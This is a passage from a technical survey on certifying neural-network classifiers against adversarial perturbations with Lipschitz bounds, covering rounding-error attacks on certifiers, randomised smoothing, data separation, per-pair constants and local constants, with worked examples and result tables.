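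An adversary who controls the weights, however, can cause false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and added constants never affect L. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the fine detail before the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of them at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, since the search may have missed some.

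A larger L would not fix this. Murray instead subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin. Murray's version has a separate constant for each pair of classes, but with the single constant L the check is

m − √2 · L · ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0,

where m is now the margin that the rounded network actually produces. E_x bounds the rounding error in a score difference at x itself, and E_ball does the same for every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz argument applies only to the exact network. The proof has to go from the rounded margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the perturbed input, and from there back to the rounded one. In the running example with L = 1 and ε = 0.9, the Lipschitz term uses up 1.27 of the margin of 1.4, so the two error terms together must be less than 0.13.

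Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and adds rounding error of its own. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic gives tighter bounds, because it measures the size of the errors and intermediate values near x. The table shows the certified robust accuracy of the three networks under each version of the check.

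| Dataset | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding bounded | Rounding bounded with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding takes up a much larger share of the margin there than on handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector, whereas the Lipschitz term grows with ε, and CIFAR-10 combines long input vectors with a small ε. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since Murray trained a network with the same hidden layers on handwritten characters and it lost less than one percentage point.

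The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It certified nothing for the manipulated networks at the standard radii, and nothing for any network in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also adapted Gram iteration to 64-bit numbers while keeping track of the rounding, which cut the time to compute the norms for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the program, which is ordinary Python that Murray tested against the verified certifier.

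### Randomised smoothing as another instance

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate of the same form, with different scores in place of the logits, even though it takes votes over noisy copies of an input and does not need the network's Lipschitz constant.

Let p_k(x) be the probability that the original classifier, called the base classifier, predicts class k after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has changed every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k(x). Now define the score

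s_k(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_k(x)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and a probability of 0.84 gives a score of about 1. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the class with the largest probability also has the largest score.

Each of these scores has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. If the base classifier predicts class k everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and x is a distance t inside that region, then p_k(x) = Φ(t/σ) and the score is t/σ. Moving x by a distance ‖δ‖₂ changes t by at most ‖δ‖₂, so it changes the score by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. A flat boundary is the worst case because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other region with the same probability can gain or lose probability faster as the centre of the noise moves.

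So a perturbation δ changes every score by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, which is a limit on the maximum norm of the change. In that norm, the one-sided bound says that a change of prediction requires a distance of at least m/2, where m is the lead of the highest score. Hence ‖δ‖₂/σ must be at least m/2, and the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. This is the standard radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), as given by Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.18, the scores are 0.67 and −0.92, and the radius is 0.40.

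The divisor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each score separately, so the leading score can fall by the full ‖δ‖₂/σ while the runner-up rises by the same amount. Converting to the Euclidean norm would not help. With K classes, the separate limits guarantee only a constant of √K/σ, and for ten classes the radius would shrink from 0.5 · σ · m to about 0.22 · σ · m.

Smoothing makes L independent of the base network. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 without noise, Delattre and colleagues computed a product of layer constants of 2.34 × 10¹⁰, which is too large to certify a useful radius. Smoothing the same network with σ = 0.5 gives scores with a constant of 2. As with logits, the certified radius also depends on the margin. A larger σ lowers the constant but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which may shrink the margin.

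In smoothing, L is known exactly, but the margin has to be estimated because nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a large network. A program estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, 10,000 in the experiments of Delattre and colleagues, and must use a lower confidence limit for p₁ and an upper one for p₂. If the certificate may fail with probability at most α, and the program computes a separate limit for each of the K classes, it is safe to allow each limit a failure probability of α/K. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample showing that α/2 is unsafe, because it accounts for only two classes even though the data determine which two they are. They also show how to group unlikely classes together, so that three to five limits are typically enough even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

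Delattre and colleagues also derive a constant smaller than 1/σ for base classifiers that are Lipschitz, which approaches 1/σ as the base classifier's constant grows. To get larger radii from it in their experiments, they estimate the base classifier's constant near each input by searching for the steepest change. Like power iteration, this search can only approach the true value from below, so they describe the resulting radii as approximations, not guarantees.

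## How far apart differently labelled inputs must be

By the pairwise bound, the logit vectors of x and x′ are at least (m + m′)/√2 apart. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, they are also at most L · ‖x − x′‖₂ apart. Therefore

‖x − x′‖₂ ≥ (m + m′)/(√2 · L) = r + r′,

where r and r′ are the certified radii of the two inputs. In the running example with L = 1, the radii are 0.99 and 0.71, so x and x′ must be at least 1.70 apart.

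The certified balls around two correctly classified inputs with different labels never overlap, because the inputs are at least as far apart as the sum of the balls' radii. The balls can touch at a single point, where the two classes tie. Balls around inputs with the same label can overlap.

If a classifier is robust at radius δ at two differently labelled inputs, the inputs are at least 2δ apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would be within δ of both, and the classifier would have to predict both labels there. Prach and Lampert (2024) make this argument for the maximum norm in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, but it also works for Euclidean distance. The bound holds for any valid certificate, whether or not it uses a Lipschitz constant.

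A method can therefore certify every point of a data set at radius ε only if differently labelled points are at least 2ε apart. For the usual ε = 36/255, this distance is 72/255, or about 0.28. If two differently labelled images are 0.2 apart, a method can certify at most one of them at this radius.

### How large the Lipschitz constant must be

Solving the same inequality for L gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant:

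L ≥ (m + m′)/(√2 · ‖x − x′‖₂).

If x and x′ in the running example were only 0.5 apart, L would have to be at least 3.4. If every input in a data set has a margin of at least m and the separation of the data is s, then L ≥ √2 · m/s.

The bound also limits how low the training loss can go when L is fixed. For two differently labelled inputs to each have a cross-entropy loss of at most 0.1, their logit vectors must be at least 3.18 apart. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore cannot reach that loss on both inputs if they are less than 3.18 apart, even if it classifies them correctly.

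The two-class version of this bound predates the work on adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) showed that 1/L acts as a margin in the older sense, the distance between the training data and the decision boundary. They wanted an equivalent of the support vector machine for data that has distances but no coordinates, such as strings compared by the number of edits between them. A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the training points.

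Their classifier is a single function h that is at least 1 on every positive training input and at most −1 on every negative one. Among such functions, they choose one with the smallest Lipschitz constant L. The decision boundary is where h = 0, so every training input is at least 1/L away from it. Today 1/L would be called a certified radius, although they were studying how well the classifier generalises, not attacks.

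The values of h on the two classes differ by at least 2, so L is at least 2/s. Von Luxburg and Bousquet prove that the following function attains this minimum:

h(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative input − distance from x to the nearest positive input)/s.

At a positive training input, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least s, so h is at least 1. Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so the Lipschitz constant of h is at most 2/s. Since h is positive exactly when the nearest training input is positive, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a large-margin classifier in this sense.

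*Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* calls the distance between the two classes the Lipschitz margin. It proves that for any continuous h that classifies the training data correctly, this margin is at least twice the distance from the training data to the decision boundary. This holds because the segment between the closest two points with different labels must cross the boundary. The paper then divides the margin by the diameter of the data, because a margin of 1 is large if the diameter is 2 and small if it is 200.

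Kontorovich and Weiss (2018), in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors*, extend the framework to many classes. They define the margin γ as half the highest score's lead over the second highest, and represent the classifier's output as a point on a star with one arm per class, at distance γ from the centre. Any path between two arms passes through the centre, so inputs on different arms satisfy γ + γ′ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, where L is now a Lipschitz constant for each score separately. Since γ = m/2, combining the maximum-norm version of the pairwise bound with the Lipschitz inequality gives the same result.

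### Separated data can always be certified

The 2ε condition is also sufficient. Suppose any two differently labelled inputs in a finite data set are at least 2ε apart. Assign the vector √2 · ε · e_k to each input with label k. Inputs with the same label then get the same vector, and those with different labels get vectors √2 · ε · √2 = 2ε apart, which is no more than the distance between the inputs. The assignment therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 on the data set.

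Kirszbraun's theorem, from 1934, states that any map from a subset of one Euclidean space into another can be extended to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant. Extending the map from the data points to all inputs therefore gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a margin of √2 · ε at every data point, so its certified radius there is √2 · ε/√2 = ε.

Extending each score separately would be more elementary, but it would give a smaller certified radius. Von Luxburg and Bousquet extend a single function h with Lipschitz constant L on the data points x_k by setting its value at x to the smallest of h(x_k) + L · ‖x − x_k‖. Each score in the construction above has constant 1/√2 on the data, and this formula preserves it. With K scores, however, the whole vector is only guaranteed to have constant √(K/2). For ten classes this is 2.24, which would reduce the certified radius from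 ε to 0.45ε.

That reduction comes only from how the certificate is computed. If no score changes by more than 1/√2 per unit of distance, the gap between two scores changes by at most √2 per unit, so a gap of √2 · ε cannot close within a distance less than ε. The separately extended scores are therefore just as robust, but proving this requires the constants of the individual scores.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove sufficiency without Kirszbraun's theorem. They score each class by the distance from x to the nearest input of that class, and predict the class with the smallest score. At a data point, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2ε. A perturbation of length ε can raise the correct class's score to at most ε and lower any other score to no lower than ε, so the worst case is a tie.

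This proof works for any measure of distance, whereas Kirszbraun's theorem can fail outside Euclidean space. For example, suppose three inputs with three different labels lie at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). In the maximum norm, they are 2 apart and each is 1 away from the origin. With ε = 1, their assigned vectors form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. A 1-Lipschitz extension would have to send the origin to a point within 1 of all three corners, but even the centre of the triangle is 1.15 away from each. The distance-based classifier still certifies all three inputs at radius 1.

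Both proofs show only that a suitable function exists. They do not show that a network of reasonable size can represent it, that training would find it, or that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. They use the labels only to check the separation. If all inputs are at least 2ε apart, including those with the same label, one could assign the labels at random and still certify every point. So a classifier that certifies its whole training set may have learned nothing that helps it classify new inputs.

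### Separations of image data sets

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image data sets in the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The data sets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. They compared every training image, and then every test image, with all the training images to find the nearest one with a different label.

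| Data set | Usual ε (maximum norm) | Required separation 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four data sets meet the condition at the usual radii if we ignore a few faulty images. The closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are more than three times as far apart as required, while SVHN exceeds the required distance by the least.

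The radius ε = 36/255 is Euclidean, so certifying every CIFAR-10 training image at that radius requires differently labelled images to be at least 0.28 apart in Euclidean distance. The measurement in the maximum norm guarantees a Euclidean separation of only 0.212, because the Euclidean distance between two images is never smaller than their distance in the maximum norm. It therefore proves that a classifier could certify every training image at a Euclidean radius of about 0.106, or 27/255, but does not establish whether one could do so at 36/255. The true Euclidean separation is probably much larger than 0.212, since it could be that small only if two images differed almost entirely in one of their 3,072 colour values.

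A training experiment by Prach and Lampert provides indirect evidence about Euclidean distances. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without altering the images between epochs, so that the networks could memorise them. One network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training set at a Euclidean radius of 1, though it did much worse on test images. Certified balls around differently labelled images cannot overlap, so any two such images that the network certified at this radius are at least 2 apart, seven times the required 0.28. This covers nearly all the training images, but a few pairs that include an uncertified image could still be close together.

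### Duplicates and overlapping classes

A few faulty images can reduce the separation of a large data set to zero. Yang and colleagues found one image in SVHN that appears twice with different labels, and another that is extremely noisy. The SVHN training figure in the table excludes three of the 73,257 training examples, which they removed. Restricted ImageNet contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

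When two identical images have different labels, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Their margins add up to at most zero, however large the classifier's Lipschitz constant is. The rest of the data set is unaffected, so the number of images a classifier must fail on is more informative than the distance between the closest pair.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes this number for two classes. It links every pair of images from opposite classes that are at most 2β apart, where β is the farthest an attacker can move an image. A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one image of each linked pair.

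Bhagoji and colleagues find the minimum error from the largest set of links in which no image appears twice. They don't count every link because one mislabelled image surrounded by fifty images of the other class creates fifty links, and excluding that image removes them all. If the largest set contains M links, a classifier must fail on at least M images. A theorem of König about graphs with two kinds of nodes shows that excluding M suitably chosen images is also enough to remove every link. The remaining images of opposite classes are more than 2β apart, so the distance-based classifier is robust on all of them. With 2,000 images per class, M = 100 would mean a minimum error of 100/4,000, or 2.5%.

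With three classes, the same count can be too low. If three images from three different classes are all within 2β of each other, only one link can be chosen without repeating an image, but two of the three images must fail. Bhagoji and colleagues left the extension to more than two classes for future work.

They applied the method in the Euclidean norm to 2,000 training images each from classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on adversarial examples had higher error under attack than the computed minimum. The gap grew with the attack budget β and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging above β = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger β on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so the early training failure there seems to come from the training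 method rather than a lack of separation between the classes.

Yang and colleagues report that such calculations give a minimum error of zero at the usual perturbation sizes. However, this result covers only the sampled images, and adding more images can reduce the distance between the closest pairs but cannot increase it.

The lower bound on L is just as sensitive to a single close pair, but averaging makes it more stable. If each input of one class is paired with an input of the other, averaging the inequality over all pairs shows that L is at least the average of (m + m′)/√2, divided by the average distance within the pairs. One conflicting duplicate barely affects either average, but the averaged bound is usually weaker because most pairs are much further apart than the closest one. The smallest average distance over all possible pairings is the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance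 between the classes. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves a related result for two classes, that the smoothness of a suitable classifier is inversely related to the distance between the class distributions.

Some classes overlap even when every label is correct. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two equally common classes that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If the clouds have standard deviation 1 in every direction and their centres are 4 apart, the minimum error against a Euclidean attacker with budget β is 1 − Φ(2 − β), however much training data is available. This minimum is 2.3% with no attacker, 6.7% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 2.

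A finite sample from the two clouds would still have a positive separation, because two randomly drawn points almost never coincide. By the converse above, some 1-Lipschitz classifier would certify every point in the sample to a radius of half that separation. A separated sample therefore doesn't show that the classes are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measurements, but argue that close images from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contained none.

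Overlap also matters in a dispute about whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and others constructed a distribution on which any highly accurate classifier does badly under attack. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this example overlap, because one feature sometimes indicates the wrong class and the others contain Gaussian noise. The example also requires perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class means. On separated data with smaller perturbations, an accurate and robust classifier exists, so they blame the observed loss of accuracy on training methods.

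### From separated data to unseen inputs

Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, reassess the 2004 framework by asking when a learner can succeed on new inputs. They start from the result that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can separate a sample of two classes with margin γ if and only if the classes are at least 2γ apart.

If points are all at least 2γ apart, this condition holds for every possible labelling of them, so knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the others. The number of examples needed in the worst case therefore grows in proportion to the largest number of points that fit in the space at least 2γ apart. Earlier work, including that of von Luxburg and Bousquet, had shown that learning is possible for every positive γ if this number is always finite. In 2026, Ashlagi and colleagues proved that this finiteness is also necessary.

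There are 2^3,072, or about 10^925, CIFAR-10-sized images in which every colour value is either 0 or 1, and any two different ones are at least 1 apart. No training set could cover every labelling of these images. Learning from real photographs can be far easier because they occupy only a tiny part of this space and their labels follow patterns, but the separation alone does not guarantee that it is easier.

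Ashlagi and colleagues therefore also study a smaller family of functions, weighted sums of the distances to individual points. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, this family is learnable in every space when the margin is at least a third of the space's diameter. For smaller margins, learning is impossible in some spaces.

Prach and Lampert give an amount of data that is enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to be robust. They assume that the inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with side length 1, and that some classifier is robust at radius δ in the maximum norm. Differently labelled inputs are then at least 2δ apart, so a training example less than δ from a test input must have the same label. If the test input is perturbed by at most δ/2, that example is still less than 3δ/2 away, while every training example with a different label is at least 3δ/2 away, so the prediction cannot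 change.

Nearly every test input must also have such a neighbour. The proof in the supplement to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* divides the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length δ, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, an average of at least 99% of test inputs share a box with a training example. For CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255, this would require 37 · 32^3,072 examples, a number with more than 4,600 digits.

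That figure assumes the images could be anywhere in the cube. For a more realistic estimate, the supplement measures how the average Euclidean distance to the nearest neighbour in CIFAR-10 falls as the training set grows. If the data effectively has d* dimensions, this distance should shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of examples. The measurements give a d* of about 28, far below the 3,072 values in each image. Even so, halving the distance takes about 270 million (2^28) times as many examples. Reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10^31 examples, compared with the 50,000 in the training set.

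The estimate of 10^31 is rough, because it extrapolates from at most 50,000 images across 26 orders of magnitude. It also applies only to the nearest-neighbour rule, which compares raw pixel values. Trained networks certify many test images with far less data, so they must be using regularities that this rule does not use.

Prach and Lampert also construct separated data on which no method can learn a robust classifier without an enormous training set. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the first d − 1 coordinates, so they are at least 2 apart, and there is a classifier that is robust at any radius below 1.

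An accurate classifier is easy to learn because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the label. But an attacker can set that coordinate to 0 with a perturbation of length δ, so a robust classifier must rely on the other coordinates. If a combination of their values is missing from the training data, its label can't be inferred from the data. With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions and about 4.2 million combinations. The training data contain at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy, averaged over all possible labelling rules, is at most 50.6%.

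CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same problem. Prach and Lampert projected its images onto the 1,024 directions in which they vary least, which together contain 0.02% of the total variance. An ordinary network trained on these projections classified 39% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 36/255, even on the training images.

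## Sharper bounds for each pair of classes

The certificates so far allow the gap between any two scores to change by up to √2 · L per unit of input distance. In many networks, the gaps between most pairs of classes never change that fast. For instance, a network might raise all its scores by the same amount when an image gets brighter, which can make L very large but leaves every gap unchanged.

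The remedy is to bound each gap directly. Let K_ij be a Lipschitz constant for the single number f_i − f_j, so that this gap never changes by more than K_ij times the distance between two inputs. By Cauchy–Schwarz, √2 · L is always a valid choice, and the smallest valid K_ij is often well below it. If class i leads at x, class j cannot catch up within a distance of (f_i(x) − f_j(x))/K_ij. The certified radius is therefore

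r = min over j ≠ i of (f_i(x) − f_j(x))/K_ij.

In the running example, f(x) = (2.0, 0.6, −0.4), and with L = 1 the general radius was 0.99. Suppose that K₁₂ = 0.5 and K₁₃ = 1.2. The input must then move at least 1.4/0.5 = 2.8 before the score of class 2 can equal that of class 1, and at least 2.4/1.2 = 2.0 before the score of class 3 can, so the radius is 2.0. Class 3 determines the radius despite having the lowest score, because its gap to class 1 can shrink faster than that of class 2, so a certifier that uses separate constants has to check every class.

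The same change sharpens the bound for two inputs with different labels. If x has label i and x′ has label j, the value of f_i − f_j differs between them by at least m + m′, so

‖x − x′‖₂ ≥ (m + m′)/K_ij.

This bound has no factor of √2, like the scalar bound for a single output. With K₁₂ = 0.5, the two inputs of the running example must be at least 2.4/0.5 = 4.8 apart. The earlier bound required only 1.70.

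Sharper constants do not help with rounding errors. The certifier for which Murray found false certificates already used a separate constant for each pair.

### A linear last layer

In most classifiers, K_ij is easy to bound because the last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn x into a vector of features g(x), and the last layer computes f(x) = W g(x) + b. Write w_i for row i of W, which produces the score of class i. The constants in b cancel when one compares two inputs, so the change in f_i − f_j is the inner product of w_i − w_j with g(x) − g(x′). By Cauchy–Schwarz, it is at most

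‖w_i − w_j‖₂ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂.

If the features have Lipschitz constant L_g, it follows that

K_ij ≤ L_g · ‖w_i − w_j‖₂.

Tsuzuku and colleagues state the resulting certificate as their Proposition 2, next to the general one, and use it in their experiments.

Stopping the argument before L_g comes in gives a lower bound on the distance between features. If x and x′ have labels i and j and margins m and m′, then

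‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≥ (m + m′)/‖w_i − w_j‖₂.

The distance equals the bound when g(x) − g(x′) points in the same direction as w_i − w_j and the two margins equal the logit gaps between classes i and j. The closer together the rows w_i and w_j are, the further apart the features must be to produce the same margins. If the rows are identical, the logit gap between the two classes is the same for every input, so the network cannot correctly classify both an input of class i and an input of class j.

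For comparison, the general bound uses the spectral norm of the whole matrix, which gives a factor of √2 · ‖W‖ for every pair. Take three classes and two features, with rows

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1/√2, 1/√2).

The spectral norm of W is √2, so the general factor is 2. The factors for the individual pairs are smaller:

| Classes | Factor ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ | Minimum feature distance if m + m′ = 1 |
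|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Any pair, general factor | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The general factor is too large here because W stretches features most along the diagonal. One unit of movement in that direction adds 0.71, 0.71 and 1 to the three logits. The logit vector moves by 1.41, but the gap between classes 1 and 2 does not change, and the other two gaps change by only 0.29.

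If g(x) = (1, −1), the logits are (1, −1, 0) and the margin is 1. With L_g = 1, the general certificate gives a radius of 0.5. The pair factors give 2/1.41 = 1.41 for class 2 and 1/0.77 = 1.31 for class 3, so the radius is the smaller value, 1.31. This radius is the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary in feature space.

### Arrangements that gain nothing

For some last layers, the bounds for each pair of classes are no sharper than the general bound. If the rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, any two rows are √2 apart. The spectral norm is 1, so the general factor is also √2.

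The same happens if the rows point to the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin, the arrangement in which K vectors of equal length are as far apart as possible. For three classes, the rows are three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other. They are √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, and since ‖W‖ = √1.5, the general factor is also √2 · √1.5 = √3. For K classes, both factors equal √(2K/(K − 1)).

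Adding the same vector to every row breaks this equality. Suppose each of the three simplex rows gets a third coordinate of 2. The differences between the rows stay the same, so the pair factors are still 1.73, but the spectral norm rises to √12 and the general factor to 4.90. The third feature adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cannot affect the prediction, but it makes the general certificate almost three times weaker.

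### Last-layer normalisation

Pair constants also allow a different kind of last layer. In a 1-Lipschitz network with orthogonal layers, the rows of W are orthonormal. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argue in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that this hinders training. To raise the score of one class, training can turn its row but not lengthen it. The other rows must then turn to stay perpendicular, which can undo what the network has learned about their classes. The problem should grow with the number of classes, since with 100 classes each row has to stay perpendicular to 99 others.

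Singla and colleagues keep the features 1-Lipschitz but drop the orthogonality requirement for the last layer, and certify with ‖w_i − w_j‖₂, where w_i is the i-th row of that layer's weight matrix. When the last layer was unconstrained, training often produced very long rows and small certified radii. The radii were probably small because longer rows reduce the cross-entropy loss without moving the features of different classes further apart. Length alone does not shrink the radius, since rescaling all the scores leaves it unchanged.

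Their solution, last-layer normalisation, divides each row by its length before computing the scores. Every row then has length 1 but can point in any direction. If two rows form an angle θ, their pair factor is 2 sin(θ/2), which is 1.41 at 90° and 0.77 at 45°.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, using convolutional networks of eight different depths. For the 15-layer network, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 42.92% to 47.72%. Its certified robust accuracy rose from 28.81% to 33.52% at ε = 36/255 and from 10.73% to 13.76% at ε = 108/255. All eight networks improved, although the deepest, with 40 layers, gained only 1.71 percentage points at ε = 36/255.

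On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the 40-layer network gained 3.88 points at 36/255, while the changes at the other seven depths were between −0.43 and +1.04 points. The contrast with CIFAR-100 fits the explanation that orthogonality becomes a burden when there are many classes. The gains depended on the change in training, because the new certificate gives the same radius as the old one when the rows are orthonormal.

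### Following one gap through the whole network

The bound L_g · ‖w_i − w_j‖₂ treats the last layer separately for each pair, but it still uses the worst-case constant L_g for all the layers before it. The features may change fastest in a direction that hardly affects the gap between the logits of classes i and j. One can account for this by treating f_i − f_j as a single-output network with last layer w_i − w_j, and bounding the Lipschitz constant of that network as a whole.

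The difficulty is the activation function between the layers. Without it, one could multiply the weight matrices together and take the norm of the result, which captures how the layers interact. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* introduces a method called LipLT that recovers part of this benefit. For ReLU, it uses the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

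The first term is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied before taking the norm. The second term has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. For a network that applies W₀, then ReLU, then W₁, this gives

L ≤ ½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

The bound is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖, because ‖W₁W₀‖ is also at most that product. For deeper networks, LipLT repeats the step layer by layer.

For the two maps from the introduction, (u, v) → (2u, 0.5v) followed by (u, v) → (0.5u, 2v), the product of the norms was 4. With a ReLU between them, LipLT gives a bound of ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, since the whole network applies ReLU to each coordinate.

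For the gap f₁ − f₂, the last layer becomes the single row (0.5, −2), which has length 2.06. Multiplying it by W₀ gives (1, −1), which has length 1.41. The bound on K₁₂ is ½ · 1.41 + ½ · 2.06 · 2 = 2.77. The last-layer formula with the plain norm of W₀ gives 4.12, and √2 times the plain product gives 5.66. The true value is 1.41, about half the smallest of these bounds.

The LipLT paper compares three bounds on the gap constants of networks trained with its method: K_ij computed directly, the sum of L_i and L_j (the Lipschitz constants of the two individual scores), and √2 · L. The table gives the average of each bound over all pairs of classes, with every constant computed by LipLT. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

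| Data set | K_ij | L_i + L_j | √2 · L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

The sum L_i + L_j gives a sharper bound than √2 · L in all three cases, but this is not guaranteed. For a network that returns its two inputs unchanged as scores, the sum is 2 and √2 · L is about 1.41.

On CIFAR-10, using K_ij instead of √2 · L halves the average constant, but the benefit in training was much smaller. A network trained and certified with pair constants reached 64.16% certified robust accuracy at ε = 36/255, compared with 63.19% for one trained with √2 · L. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Replacing LipLT with the plain product of norms had a much larger effect, lowering the accuracy with pair constants to 54.68%. Training probably adapts the network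 to whichever bound it uses, so comparing bounds on one finished network can exaggerate how much a sharper bound would help.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, from 45 for ten classes to 4,950 for 100 and 19,900 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the computation is the same for every pair, because the networks for different pairs differ only in their last layer. The constants for a finished network also need to be computed only once. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so the constants must be recomputed each time. For Tiny-ImageNet, the LipLT paper therefore uses the last-layer formula instead, with L_g computed by LipLT.

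### Constants that hold only near one input

All the constants so far hold for every pair of inputs, however far apart, so a steep region anywhere in the input space weakens every certificate. But a good classifier should be steep in places. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. They therefore bound each gap only within a ball of radius R around x. If K_ij(x, R) is a valid constant inside that ball, the certified radius is the smaller of R and

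min over j ≠ i of (f_i(x) − f_j(x))/K_ij(x, R).

The cap at R is necessary because the local constant applies only inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may contain steeper regions, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest radius.

Suppose that the input is a single number t and that the gap f₁ − f₂ equals 1 for all t up to 0, falls with slope −10 to reach −1 at t = 0.2, and stays there. The prediction changes at t = 0.1, so the input t = −1 is 1.1 from the boundary. The global constant of 10 gives this input a radius of 1/10 = 0.1. The gap does not change within a distance of 1 of the input, so the local constant there is 0 and the radius is capped at 1, the radius of the ball. Any larger ball includes part of the slope, so its local constant is 10 and the quotient is again 0.1.

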